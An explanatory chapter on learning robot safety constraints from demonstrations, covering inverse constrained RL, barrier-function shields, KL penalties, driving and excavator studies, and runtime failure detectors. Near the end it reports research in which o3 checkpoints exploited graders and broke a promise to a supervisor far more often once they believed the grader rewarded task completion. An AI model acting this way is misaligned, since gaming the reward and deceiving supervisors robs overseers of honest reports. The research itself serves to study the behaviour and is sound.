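A list of banned squares suits a grid, but a robot arm has a continuous range of positions and movements. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network, ζ, which takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Multiplying these numbers over all the steps gives a score for the whole trip. Training alternates between the policy and the network:

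1. Use constrained RL to train a policy that earns as much of the known reward as it can while keeping to what the network currently allows.
2. Record some of this policy's trips.
3. Adjust the network to raise ζ for what the expert did and lower it for what the policy did.
4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the expert.

The first vial policy crosses the walkway. Both the policy and the chemist start at one bench and finish at the other, so the upward and downward adjustments roughly cancel at the benches. The walkway gets only downward adjustments, so ζ falls there. The next policy takes the detour, the adjustments cancel everywhere, and learning stops. An extra term pulls ζ towards 1 so that the network forbids as little as possible.

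In one test, an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a coin tile on a rectangular track. An agent trained on the reward alone stepped back and forth on one tile. With a constraint inferred from an expert who drove round the track, the agent drove round too.

Anwar and colleagues also learned a constraint from one simulated four-legged robot and applied it to two others, one with two legs disabled and one with a different body and task. Both performed as well as the expert. Constraints learned by two alternative methods also prevented every violation, but agents that obeyed them earned less reward than agents without a learned constraint, probably because the constraints forbade too much. Counting only safety violations would not have distinguished the three methods.

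Like most IRL, the procedure should run in a simulator, because its first policies break the rule. It also needs a correct reward for the goal. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that IRL learns a reward and assumes there are no constraints, while this approach learns constraints and assumes the reward is available. Suppose the chemist takes the detour to collect a label from a printer. The engineer's reward doesn't mention labels, so the program would attribute the detour to a ban on the walkway.

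### Penalties, limits and strict bans

Ten detours out of ten are only weak evidence for a strict ban. A penalty of w = 6.2, inferred earlier from a chemist who took the detour nine times in ten, would produce ten detours in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A strict ban would make ten detours certain, so the recordings are only about three times as likely under the ban as under the penalty. The chemist would have to take the detour 44 times in a row for the recordings to be 100 times as likely under the ban.

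In the original room, a robot that optimises perfectly takes the detour whether it has the penalty or the ban. Now suppose new furniture lengthens the detour to 12 steps, so it scores 20 − 12 = 8. Crossing scores 16 − 6.2 = 9.8, so the robot with the penalty crosses, while the robot with the ban still takes the detour.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example and describe a third possibility, a soft constraint. This is a limit on the average cost per trip, like the earlier limit on spills in constrained RL. A chemist who crosses once in ten trips might be keeping to a limit of 0.1 crossings per trip. A robot that maximises its reward under this limit will use the whole allowance:

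| What the robot learned | Trips that cross, 8-step detour | Trips that cross, 12-step detour |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 6.2 | 0% | 100% |
| Limit of one crossing in ten trips | 10% | 10% |
| Strict ban | 0% | 0% |

If one crossing in 1,000 ends in a spill, the robot with the limit spills once in 10,000 trips in either room. The robot with the penalty never spills in the first room and spills once in 1,000 trips in the second.

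Whether to use a penalty or a ban depends on why the chemist avoids the walkway. If the chemist weighs the risk against the time, a penalty describes this better and a ban is wasteful. For instance, if the detour takes more than 20 steps, going round scores below zero, so a robot with a ban would leave the vial on its bench. The laboratory would probably want that for an open vial of acid. A ban seems the better default where a mistake could injure someone, as long as the machine can stop safely, which an excavator can't do with a full bucket over somebody's head.

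### Actions that nobody took

The main weakness of constraint inference is that an action missing from the recordings may be forbidden, useless or merely unusual.

Suppose a fragile balance stands in a far corner of the laboratory, and the route through that corner takes 14 steps and scores 6. With the walkway banned, the formula predicts that the chemist will take the 8-step detour on 99.75% of trips. Even if the corner is allowed, the chance that ten recordings never include it is about 98%. Banning the corner would raise this only to 100%, which is too small a gain for the program to add the ban. If someone later moves the destination bench, the robot may carry the vial straight past the balance. Scobee and Sastry's program missed a banned diagonal move in a grid test for the same reason. The move led away from the goal, so it was likely to be absent from all 100 demonstrations even without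 a ban.

Habits cause the opposite error. Suppose the room has two equally long detours, one round each end of the walkway, and the chemist always turns left. The formula gives each detour a probability of one half, so the chance of ten left turns is 1 in 1,024. Adding a ban on the right-hand end raises that chance to 1. It also reduces the mismatch between predictions and recordings by about 0.69, well above Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1 for adding a ban. The robot would then never go right, even when a trolley blocked the left.

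Preferring fewer or smaller bans helps limit false ones, but it doesn't help with the balance in the corner. Lindner and colleagues take a more cautious approach, which allows only mixtures of what the experts did and treats everything else as unsafe. It works without knowledge of the experts' rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that this approach can make a robot do very badly on new tasks.

### Demonstrations of several tasks

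A better way to separate rules from habits is to record the expert doing different jobs in the same room. If the chemist also fetches flasks from a shelf at the right-hand end, the program can no longer treat that end as off limits. If the shortest route for another job runs through the far corner and the chemist goes around it, that is evidence that the corner is off limits.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turn this into an algorithm. Each task has its own known reward, and all of them share one unknown constraint, c, which gives a cost to each state and action. In every round, the program trains a separate policy for each task under the current constraint. It then looks for the c that maximises

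Σₖ [J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)]

J is the expected total cost of a trip, πₖ is the learned policy for task k, and πₖᴱ is the expert's. The new constraint therefore makes the learned policies as costly as possible compared with the experts. Forbidding a place raises the cost of any expert who visits it, which works against this aim even if the experts on the other tasks never go there.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. The experts performed ten tasks, each a walk from one of two starting points to a cell on the far side. A network trained on one task inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Combining the outputs of ten separately trained networks didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered roughly the right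 maze, and the learned policies matched the experts on both reward and violations.

Recordings of more tasks still can't distinguish between two possible constraints that differ only in places where no expert goes. Kim and colleagues give conditions under which only the true constraint fits the recordings, but these are very demanding. There must be as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must restrict every one of those experts. A room with 100 squares and four possible moves would need 400 expert policies.

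They argue that a robot doesn't need the exact constraint if its future tasks resemble the recorded ones. They prove that if enough recorded tasks are drawn at random from the same source as the new ones, the robot will be almost as safe as the experts on average over new tasks. This is a reasonable goal for routine deliveries, but a good average could hide a dangerous failure on a rare job that nobody recorded, such as moving a leaking container.

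### Barrier functions learned from near misses

The engineer can fill some of these gaps by asking people to show what they consider too close to danger. A robot can use this information through a control barrier function, h, which gives each state a number. The number is at least 0 in safe states and below 0 in dangerous ones. A filter, or shield, then checks each action that the policy proposes and changes any that would make h fall too fast. The condition is

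(h(next state) − h(current state)) / Δt + α(h(current state)) ≥ 0

Δt is the time between commands, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot can therefore approach danger quickly from far away, but has to slow down as it gets nearer and can't cross the boundary.

For the vial, let h be the distance in metres to the edge of the walkway and let α(h) = 2h. The robot may then approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is half a metre away, 0.2 metres per second at 10 centimetres, and 0 at the edge. A filter that blocked only the last move onto the walkway might act too late for the robot to stop. If a machine can't brake instantly, h also has to depend on its speed.

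Engineers have usually written h by hand, like the constraints they add to RL. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes SECURE, which learns h from people. A network can't learn where danger begins from safe demonstrations alone, but nobody should have to demonstrate an injury, so SECURE also uses near-dangerous states. For example, people move an arm towards a stationary robot to show what feels too close, or tilt a cup further than they would like. The network learns to give positive numbers to demonstrated safe states and negative numbers to near-dangerous ones.

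When the robot runs, SECURE samples a batch of actions from the policy and keeps those that satisfy the condition. If enough remain, it averages them to stay close to the policy's behavior. It then checks the average, because averaging safe actions can produce a dangerous one. If the average fails, SECURE uses the safe action closest to it. If too few of the sampled actions are safe, it samples more widely.

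Yang and colleagues compared SECURE with behaviour cloning and adversarial IRL on two simulated tasks and one real one:

| Task | Measure | Behaviour cloning | Adversarial IRL | SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among 16 randomly moving cars | Success | 17.9% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| | Dangerous | 65.7% | 75.4% | 4.2% |
| Pushing a top-heavy block | Success | 22.7% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| | Dangerous | 72.3% | 31.3% | 0% |
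| Cutting food near a person's arm (real robot) | Success | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| | Dangerous | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the cutting task, the two older methods usually finished the job, but the knife touched the person's arm every time. With SECURE, the robot waited for the arm to move and then carried on. Part of this difference comes from the 450 near-dangerous states that SECURE learned from, which the other methods could not use. Each method had only ten trials, and SECURE's result of no contacts in ten is compatible with a true contact rate as high as about one in four.

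Yang and colleagues ran a user study to test whether people without robotics training could teach the system. Twelve participants each spent less than an hour guiding a robot arm through serving coffee, then showing which arm positions and cup angles they considered safe or unsafe. The researchers trained policies and barrier functions on either one person's data or everyone's, and participants rated all four combinations while reaching for a book near the robot. A policy trained on everyone's data with a personal barrier function got the highest ratings, including 35.4 out of 42 for safety. One participant described a personal barrier as "exactly how I defined my comfort zone", while another found the shared one "overly safe".

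The differences between the four combinations were not statistically significant. All four used a barrier function, so the study can't show how much safer people felt with one than without.

The quality of a learned barrier depends on its examples. In a simple simulated test where the correct answer was known, the network wrongly classed 4.1% of unsafe states as safe. When safe examples greatly outnumbered near-dangerous ones, the barrier became too permissive. Yang and colleagues also report good results with up to half of the labels wrong. This is hard to interpret, because if there were equal numbers of each label, flipping half at random would leave nothing to learn.

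The filter also has to predict what each action will do. This is fairly easy for the position of an arm or the angle of a cup, but much harder for sloshing liquid. A laboratory could instead use a barrier on tilt and speed, but would have to check that staying within it prevents spills. SECURE also assumes that every state in the ordinary demonstrations is safe, so an expert's bad habits become part of the safe region. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the method's safety as empirical rather than guaranteed.

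### Recent methods and open questions

Some newer methods do not try to recover the rule. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, point out a problem with scoring whole trips by multiplying the scores of their steps. If each of 1,000 motor commands scores 0.999, the trip scores only 0.37, even though every command looks safe. One doubtful step can also give a trip a low score even if the robot recovers immediately. A high reward can also make a trip attractive despite steps whose safety is uncertain.

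The SafeQIL method evaluates each step separately. The agent earns the task's reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty in states that don't. Training also keeps the value of an unfamiliar state from rising above that of the closest demonstrated one. A robot that has drifted off course therefore has an incentive to return to familiar states. But SafeQIL still uses familiarity as a substitute for safety, so it can't distinguish an unusual action from a forbidden one.

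*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026) learns a collision-avoidance constraint without any unsafe examples by assuming that the expert acts optimally. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (October 2026) learns constraints from visual demonstrations. In principle, keypoints on the rim and base of a vial could express a rule to keep it upright, and that rule might still apply to a vial of a different shape.

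Liu and colleagues list several problems that remained open in 2024. Inferring the reward and the constraints together is even more ambiguous than inferring either alone. Learning from a fixed set of recordings, with no further practice, gives unstable results that depend heavily on the program's settings and the mixture of good and bad trips. Researchers had tested constraint inference mostly in simulators and had done little to check whether the learned constraints carry over to real machines.

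Most methods also learn fixed rules, although many real rules depend on the situation. Liu and colleagues describe a driving benchmark that uses a minimum gap of 20 metres between cars. At 40 metres per second, a car covers that distance in half a second, which leaves the driver almost no time to react. At 5 metres per second, it takes four seconds, and the same gap may be needlessly long in heavy traffic.

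The chemist may avoid the walkway only when people are around. The program would infer a permanent ban from daytime recordings alone, so the robot would take a slightly longer route than necessary at night. If the program had only nighttime recordings, in which the chemist crosses freely, it would infer no ban, and the robot would also cross during the day, when people are around. The engineer needs recordings from both times and a sensor that detects people on the walkway.

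## Improving on the demonstrations with reinforcement learning

Behaviour cloning does not train a policy to outperform the expert. Suppose the chemist always takes an 8-step detour, although an equally safe one takes 6 steps. A policy that took the shorter route would match the recordings less well, so training would push it back to 8. A cloned policy can do slightly better than the experts by averaging out their random variations, but it keeps the delays and habits they share. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a study by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, treats the quality of the demonstrations as an upper limit on what imitation can achieve.

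RL can pass that ceiling because it scores results. Starting from a copied policy also avoids most random exploration. An agent that picks one of four directions at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance, or (¼)⁸, of following a particular 8-step detour. A copied policy that picks the chemist's direction 95% of the time completes the detour on 66% of trips, so the agent gets useful feedback almost at once. But the copied policy still goes wrong on about a third of trips, and during RL the agent will try variations the chemist never showed it.

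### Penalising distance from the copied policy

To keep those variations small, engineers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the copied policy, π₀:

maximise E[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the actions the new policy π takes. It is zero when π is identical to the copied policy π₀, and large when π often takes actions that π₀ rarely took. β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence.

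Suppose the engineer uses the original vial reward, with no penalty for the walkway. The chemist never crosses, but the copied policy makes an error and crosses on one trip in 1,000. Crossing scores 4 points more than the detour, so RL multiplies the odds of crossing by e^(4/β):

| β | Trips that cross after RL |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% |

A large β keeps the robot mostly off the walkway, but it also blocks improvements. Suppose the copied policy takes the safe 6-step route as rarely as it crosses the walkway. The safe route gains only 2 points, so with β at 1, the robot would take it on about 0.7% of trips and cross the walkway on 5%. Any β small enough for the robot to learn the safe route makes crossing even more common. The penalty doesn't distinguish between the two routes because it depends only on how often the copied policy took each one.

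The penalty does give complete protection against anything the copied policy never does, since the distance would be infinite. In a small simulated example, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that a trait can spread without earning any reward if it tends to accompany rewarded actions, but can't spread if no action displays it. However, neural networks rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero.

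Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this matters because the penalty measures distance from a copy of the expert, and the copy is least reliable in unfamiliar situations. A careful predictor should be unsure there, so it gives some probability to actions the expert would never take. RL can then make those actions common with only a small penalty. In the vial example, if the copy crosses once in 1,000 trips, a policy that does the same gets no penalty, even though it is infinitely far from the chemist, who never crosses.

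They prove a stronger result for an idealised predictor. When a new event is simple to describe, some policy close to the predictor earns nearly the highest possible reward, no matter how safe the demonstrators were. Adding demonstrations helps only extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

Nobody can build that ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model, Mixtral. It played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited its total distance from the original model to 20 units per conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The first few silences accounted for most of the distance. After that, the original model also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no distance. When another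 language model compared transcripts, it chose the original teacher 89% of the time.

A silent teacher is a mild outcome, but the experiment shows why engineers should look at the total distance instead of the average per step. Switching the vial robot from the detour to the walkway on every trip takes a total distance of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 units. Spread over 1,000 motor commands, that averages less than 0.007 per command, which would be easy to overlook.

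Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious copy of the expert. It would consider several plausible models of the expert, give each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and ask for help when these probabilities add up to too little. In theory, an agent that stays close to this copy is guaranteed to stay close to the expert. But nobody yet knows how to compute the copy efficiently, and someone must be available to answer when the agent asks for help.

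### An excavator with several kinds of teacher

*ExT*, the excavator system from ETH Zurich, used a different teacher for each part of the job, then trained one network to copy them all:

| Task | Teacher | Demonstrations | Result of the copy in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digging | RL agent | 150,000 | 98.8% success |
| Dumping a full bucket | Script | 150,000 | 1.6 cm average error |
| Moving the arm back | Script | 150,000 | 0.8 cm average error |
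| Recovering after hitting a buried object | Human operator | 2,000 | 99.5% success |

Digging suited RL because the right movement depends on how the soil resists, and the team had both a simulator and a reward. The RL agent succeeded in about 98% of episodes, and the team kept only those. Moving through air needed no learning, so a program planned a path and a standard controller followed it. This produced the equivalent of 30 days of work in under two hours on one graphics card.

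The team used a human operator where it had neither an RL expert nor a script. The operator recorded all 2,000 recoveries in simulation in about three hours. A network trained only on these recordings completed the digging before the collision 59% of the time, compared with 99% when it was also trained on the ordinary digging demonstrations.

The copied policy then ran a real excavator without further training. It missed the bucket's target position by an average of 3.6 cm when dumping and 2.2 cm when moving the arm. It completed six full cycles of digging, dumping and returning, at 36 seconds each, with a simple program choosing which task came next. The team also showed it recovering from a buried rock. Six cycles show that the transfer worked, but they are far too few to estimate how often the policy would fail on a building site.

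Two further experiments, both in simulation, tested how well the policy could learn something new. In the first, the team took a network that could already dig and move the arm and trained it on 1,000 demonstrations of dumping. It succeeded in 24 of 25 tests (96%), while a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 25 (12%), a difference too large to be luck. However, dumping mostly consists of moving the arm and then opening the bucket, so the first network's earlier training was unusually relevant.

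The second experiment used RL to adapt the digging to stair-shaped depth limits, unfamiliar soil and a narrower bucket. Before this training, the copy's success fell about as much in these conditions as its RL teacher's did, so copying had passed on the teacher's weaknesses as well as its skill. After 600,000 simulated steps of RL, the copy did well in all three conditions and could still dig in the original ones. The teacher did poorly after the same number of steps. After 115 million steps, it mastered the new conditions but lost much of its ability in the original ones. The two had different kinds of network, so the demonstrations may not fully explain the copy's advantage.

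The team ran this RL with the distance penalty, setting β at 0.02, and without it. Practising digging without the penalty made the policy much less accurate at moving the arm, which it wasn't practising. The penalty preserved most of that skill and changed success in the new digging conditions by at most 1.3 percentage points. It would not have kept the bucket away from a bystander, since the policy's input doesn't include bystanders.

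### Driving in rare and dangerous situations

Ordinary driving is easy to record in bulk, but near-collisions are rare. A policy trained to copy human drivers also gets no direct information about what a collision is. A path that clips a parked car by 10 cm can match the human driver's path almost perfectly, so training barely penalizes the collision.

In 2022, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, added a simple reward to deal with this. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and trained a policy to

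maximise E[ total reward ] + λ E[ log π(expert's action | recorded situation) ]

The reward subtracts points only when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. A car 0.4 metres from another vehicle loses 0.6 points at that moment. The car has to learn everything else, such as sensible speeds and traffic rules, from imitation.

Unlike the distance penalty, the second term applies only to recorded situations, so the reward alone guides the policy in situations unlike any recording. In those situations, the distance penalty would still pull the policy towards the guess of the copied policy, π₀, where that guess is least reliable.

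Lu and colleagues trained each method on the most difficult tenth of the recordings, then tested it in simulated 10-second scenes. A failure was a collision or leaving the road:

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
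| RL alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combination had 38% fewer failures than the best imitation method. Over all scenes it was no better, and it covered less ground, as one would expect when the reward penalises closeness and doesn't reward progress. In a separate test, adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a large loss of safety.

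Some of the remaining failures came from the simulator. The other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react, so if the policy braked where the human hadn't, the car behind might drive into it. In a small sample, this accounted for 15 of the combined method's 40 failures, compared with 6 of 40 for the better imitation method. Another 7 of the combined method's failures involved drifting into the wrong lane or merging badly, which the reward didn't cover.

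Waymo has since moved away from replay. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) calls replay insufficient and describes simulated traffic that responds to the car, which makes RL more useful. Waymo also has a model that generates camera and laser images of rare events (Waymo, 2026). It can continue a real recording into an encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way.

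Other researchers disagree about how much imitation to keep. *CLEAR* (2026) starts with the path planned by an imitation-trained model and uses RL to learn corrections to it. An engineer could cap these corrections, which would limit the distance from the copied policy in metres instead of probabilities. *DriveZero* (2026) uses no human trajectories. Its driver learned by RL in simulation and scored higher than recordings of human drivers on nuPlan, a standard benchmark. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report matching that performance with agents trained entirely on synthetic data, in traffic made up of other learning agents.

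These results suggest that driving doesn't have to be learned from people. With a fast enough simulator, agents that practice extensively with a reward can do better than imitation on the benchmarks, including in scenes that imitation handles badly. But a benchmark score, like the reward, is a hand-written measure of good driving, so it is weaker evidence than a record of few crashes on real roads. Agents that learn only from each other may also develop habits that human drivers don't expect. *DriveZero* cites work in which a small amount of human driving data made such agents follow human conventions. Demonstrations may therefore remain useful for teaching these conventions even if RL replaces them for teaching collision avoidance.

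### Practice on real robots

Some tasks, such as folding clothes, can't be simulated well enough, so the robot has to practise in the real world. This used to take a very large number of attempts. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) mentions an early RL project that used more than 580,000 real grasps. Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 improved with only hundreds or a few thousand attempts per task, because it began as a capable policy trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

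After further training on demonstrations of the task, each round of practice has three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct it.
2. A second network learns to predict the value of each moment, which is minus the number of steps left until success, or a large negative number if the attempt is going to fail.
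3. The policy trains on all the data, with a label on each action for whether it made the outlook better than predicted. When the robot runs, it asks the policy for an action with the "better" label.

The label in the third step depends on the action's advantage:

advantage = reward for the step + value afterwards − value before

Each step has a reward of −1. If the network predicts 8 more steps before an action and 6 after it, the advantage is −1 − 6 + 8 = +1, so the action was better than expected. In effect, the policy copies the better parts of its own behaviour, which keeps it fairly close to what it already did, much as the distance penalty would. The policy also learns from failures, because they are examples of what the other label means.

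On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In another test, the robot practiced on a T-shirt that it often folded with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. Assembling boxes was harder. Each round included 600 attempts that the robot made alone and 360 in which an operator could step in to correct it. The robot got slower after the first round, then doubled its output after the second.

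Amin and colleagues always label human corrections as better actions, but they don't expect corrections alone to be enough, because interventions disrupt the task, vary in quality and do little to make the robot faster. Corrections work best for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot something it would not have tried. Ordinary practice can then improve the details.

The team needed people to judge attempts, make corrections and put everything back in place. Automating the judging could save work, but in the RoboReward experiments, RL was much less effective when a general-purpose robotics model judged the attempts than when a person did.

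Spilled coffee counted as a failure in the espresso tests, but Amin and colleagues do not report spills separately. A robot that spilled on one attempt in 100 would spill about 12 times in 1,200 attempts. That is far fewer than the thousands of failures in learning from scratch. It would be tolerable with water, but a laboratory couldn't allow it with acid.

### Where the reward problem returns

The π\*0.6 reward subtracts 1 for each step and a large amount for failure. Apart from the failure penalty, it is much like the engineer's original vial reward, and it also has no specific penalty for crossing the walkway. Suppose the copied vial policy crosses the walkway once in 1,000 trips. The chance of at least one crossing in a round of 600 attempts is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. If nothing spills, a person checking only for delivery will label the trip a success. The value network predicted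 8 steps at the start, and only 3 remain after the first step onto the walkway, so the advantage is −1 − 3 + 8 = +4, and training labels the turn onto the walkway as an excellent move.

A policy that copies the chemist stays off the walkway even if the reward doesn't penalize crossing it, so the gap in the reward didn't show during imitation. Once RL begins, the engineer has to make sure that whoever labels the attempts is using the worker's list of things to avoid. Here, marking every crossing as a failure would be enough. Any constraint the engineer has inferred from the demonstrations should also apply during practice.

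Developers train language models in the same order. A model first learns to predict text written by people, usually including demonstrations of good answers. RL then rewards answers that score well with a grader, which may be another model or a program that runs tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* finds that models often learn to exploit loopholes at this stage without being told to. A language model can also reason about the grader and what it rewards, which a drawer-opening policy presumably can't do.

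Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and measured it in OpenAI's o3 model. They used versions saved at four points during one RL run, which trained capabilities and included no safety training. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the two agree. So the researchers made them disagree:

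1. They wrote thousands of artificial documents describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour.

They taught the preferences through training because a model that read them in its instructions might suspect a test. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. It broke the promise at these rates:

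| Version of the model | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would score well, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

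The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided with the grader more often when it conflicted with users, leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two, possibly because the models recalled the documents less often on those. The results are more credible because the method mostly identified the right target in models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please a particular party. Still, the results come from one RL run and from versions of o3 without the safety training a developer would normally add.

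One explanation is that working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every training task, while most other habits help in only a few. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely. This is a problem because adding variety is the usual way to fix a policy that has learned the wrong cue. For example, moving the bowl would reveal that the coffee robot relied on it. But a model that correctly predicts its grader keeps scoring well however much the tasks vary.

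An engineer can get some protection by keeping one measurement out of training. If a person labels the vial robot's trips from video, RL will favour trips that look clean on video, including any with a spill that the camera misses. Weighing the vial before and after a sample of trips would reveal those spills, as long as the weights never become part of the reward.

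## Watching the policy at work and falling back when it is unsure

Even after practice, a policy will eventually face a situation that nobody recorded, and it will still produce an action. The robot chemist's network turns any 29 numbers into seven. Training shapes the output only for inputs that resemble the recordings, so for other inputs the output is essentially a guess, and nothing in the output shows that. If a trolley blocks the vial robot's detour for the first time, the policy may command full speed ahead, just as it does on a clear floor.

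Policies that output probabilities have the same problem, because they learned the probabilities from the same recordings. At the edge of the walkway, such a policy might correctly give left and right 50% each. In front of the trolley, it might give 99% to going forward.

The split between left and right reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the data, and another thousand recordings wouldn't reduce it. The trolley causes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data, and a few recordings with a trolley in the way could remove it. A program that monitors the robot mainly needs to detect epistemic uncertainty early enough for a person or a fallback controller to take over before errors compound. A barrier function doesn't do this, because it guards only against dangers that somebody has already described or shown.

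### Disagreement among several policies

One way to detect missing data is to train an ensemble of several policies for the same task and compare their actions. The policies start from different random weights and may train on different samples of the demonstrations. They agree in situations with many demonstrations, because each is trained to match them, but may disagree where demonstrations are scarce.

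Suppose five vial policies each output a steering command between −1 (left) and +1 (right):

| Situation | Commands from the five policies | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar left turn | −1.00, −1.00, −0.98, −0.96, −0.96 | 0.0003 |
| Trolley in the way | −1.0, −0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Two equally good detours | −1, −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0.96 |

The variance is high for the trolley, but it is even higher for the two detours, which the recordings cover well. This can easily happen in practice, because policies trained on the same recordings may learn to steer in different directions, as Zhang and colleagues found. The alarm may still be useful there, because a robot that averages the values in the last row steers at −0.2, almost straight onto the walkway.

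An ensemble can also agree on the wrong action. If every coffee demonstration has the cup next to a bowl, all five policies may look for the bowl. Running many networks also takes a lot of computation. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) left ensembles out of its comparison for that reason, and because earlier work got better results from a novelty test that needs less computation.

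### Unfamiliar observations and calibrated alarms

Random network distillation, the test that needs less computation, uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second is trained to reproduce the first one's output on observations from successful runs. The two outputs are close on familiar observations and usually differ more on unfamiliar ones, so the difference serves as a novelty score.

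The engineer then needs a threshold for the alarm, and can set one from successful runs alone using conformal prediction. In the simplest version, the threshold is the highest score seen in 19 successful runs. If the robot makes another successful run under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm on the new run is 1 in 20.

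FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues' system, uses a threshold that changes during the task because some stages normally produce higher scores than others. The threshold at time t is the average score of successful runs at that moment, plus a margin calculated to keep false alarms below a chosen rate.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so an alarm that never went off would satisfy it. To measure both kinds of error, Xu and colleagues averaged the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Guessing would score 50% on this measure. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots folding a towel or wiping up a spill.

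The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. When the real robots started with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, thresholds set from ordinary runs sometimes flagged nearly every successful run. Many of those runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Recalibrating on successful runs in the new conditions helped, but someone has to notice the change and collect those runs.

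The best novelty score was also fast, taking about 0.04 seconds to calculate. An older method, which compares 256 predicted action sequences at each step, took 1.45 seconds and usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have finished.

### Checking the action as well as the observation

A policy can often cope with a new situation, so an alarm based on novelty alone goes off too often. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, which raises an alarm only if, over a short recent period, both the observations have been unfamiliar and the policy's actions have been uncertain.

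FIPER measures action uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. It samples many actions from one policy, sorts them into bins and calculates −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of actions in each bin. If half of the sampled vial commands are −1 and half are +1, the variance is 1 and the entropy is 0.69. If the commands are spread evenly over ten bins between −1 and +1, the variance falls to 0.33 but the entropy rises to 2.3. Entropy therefore stays fairly low when the policy has two clear options and rises when its actions are scattered with no clear option.

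On five tasks, FIPER averaged 78% on the same measure of accuracy, compared with 69% for the score that did best in FAIL-Detect. Results ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. FIPER needed only 10 successful runs for each real task and 50 for each simulated one.

The engineer can also have the alarm go off when either signal is high. To see the difference, suppose the vial robot fails on 95 of 1,000 trips, and that the average detection rates from the five tasks apply to it:

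| Alarm goes off when | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high, calibrated band | 68 | 27 | 145 |
| Both signals are high, more sensitive threshold | 86 | 9 | 317 |
| Either signal is high, constant threshold | 88 | 7 | 516 |

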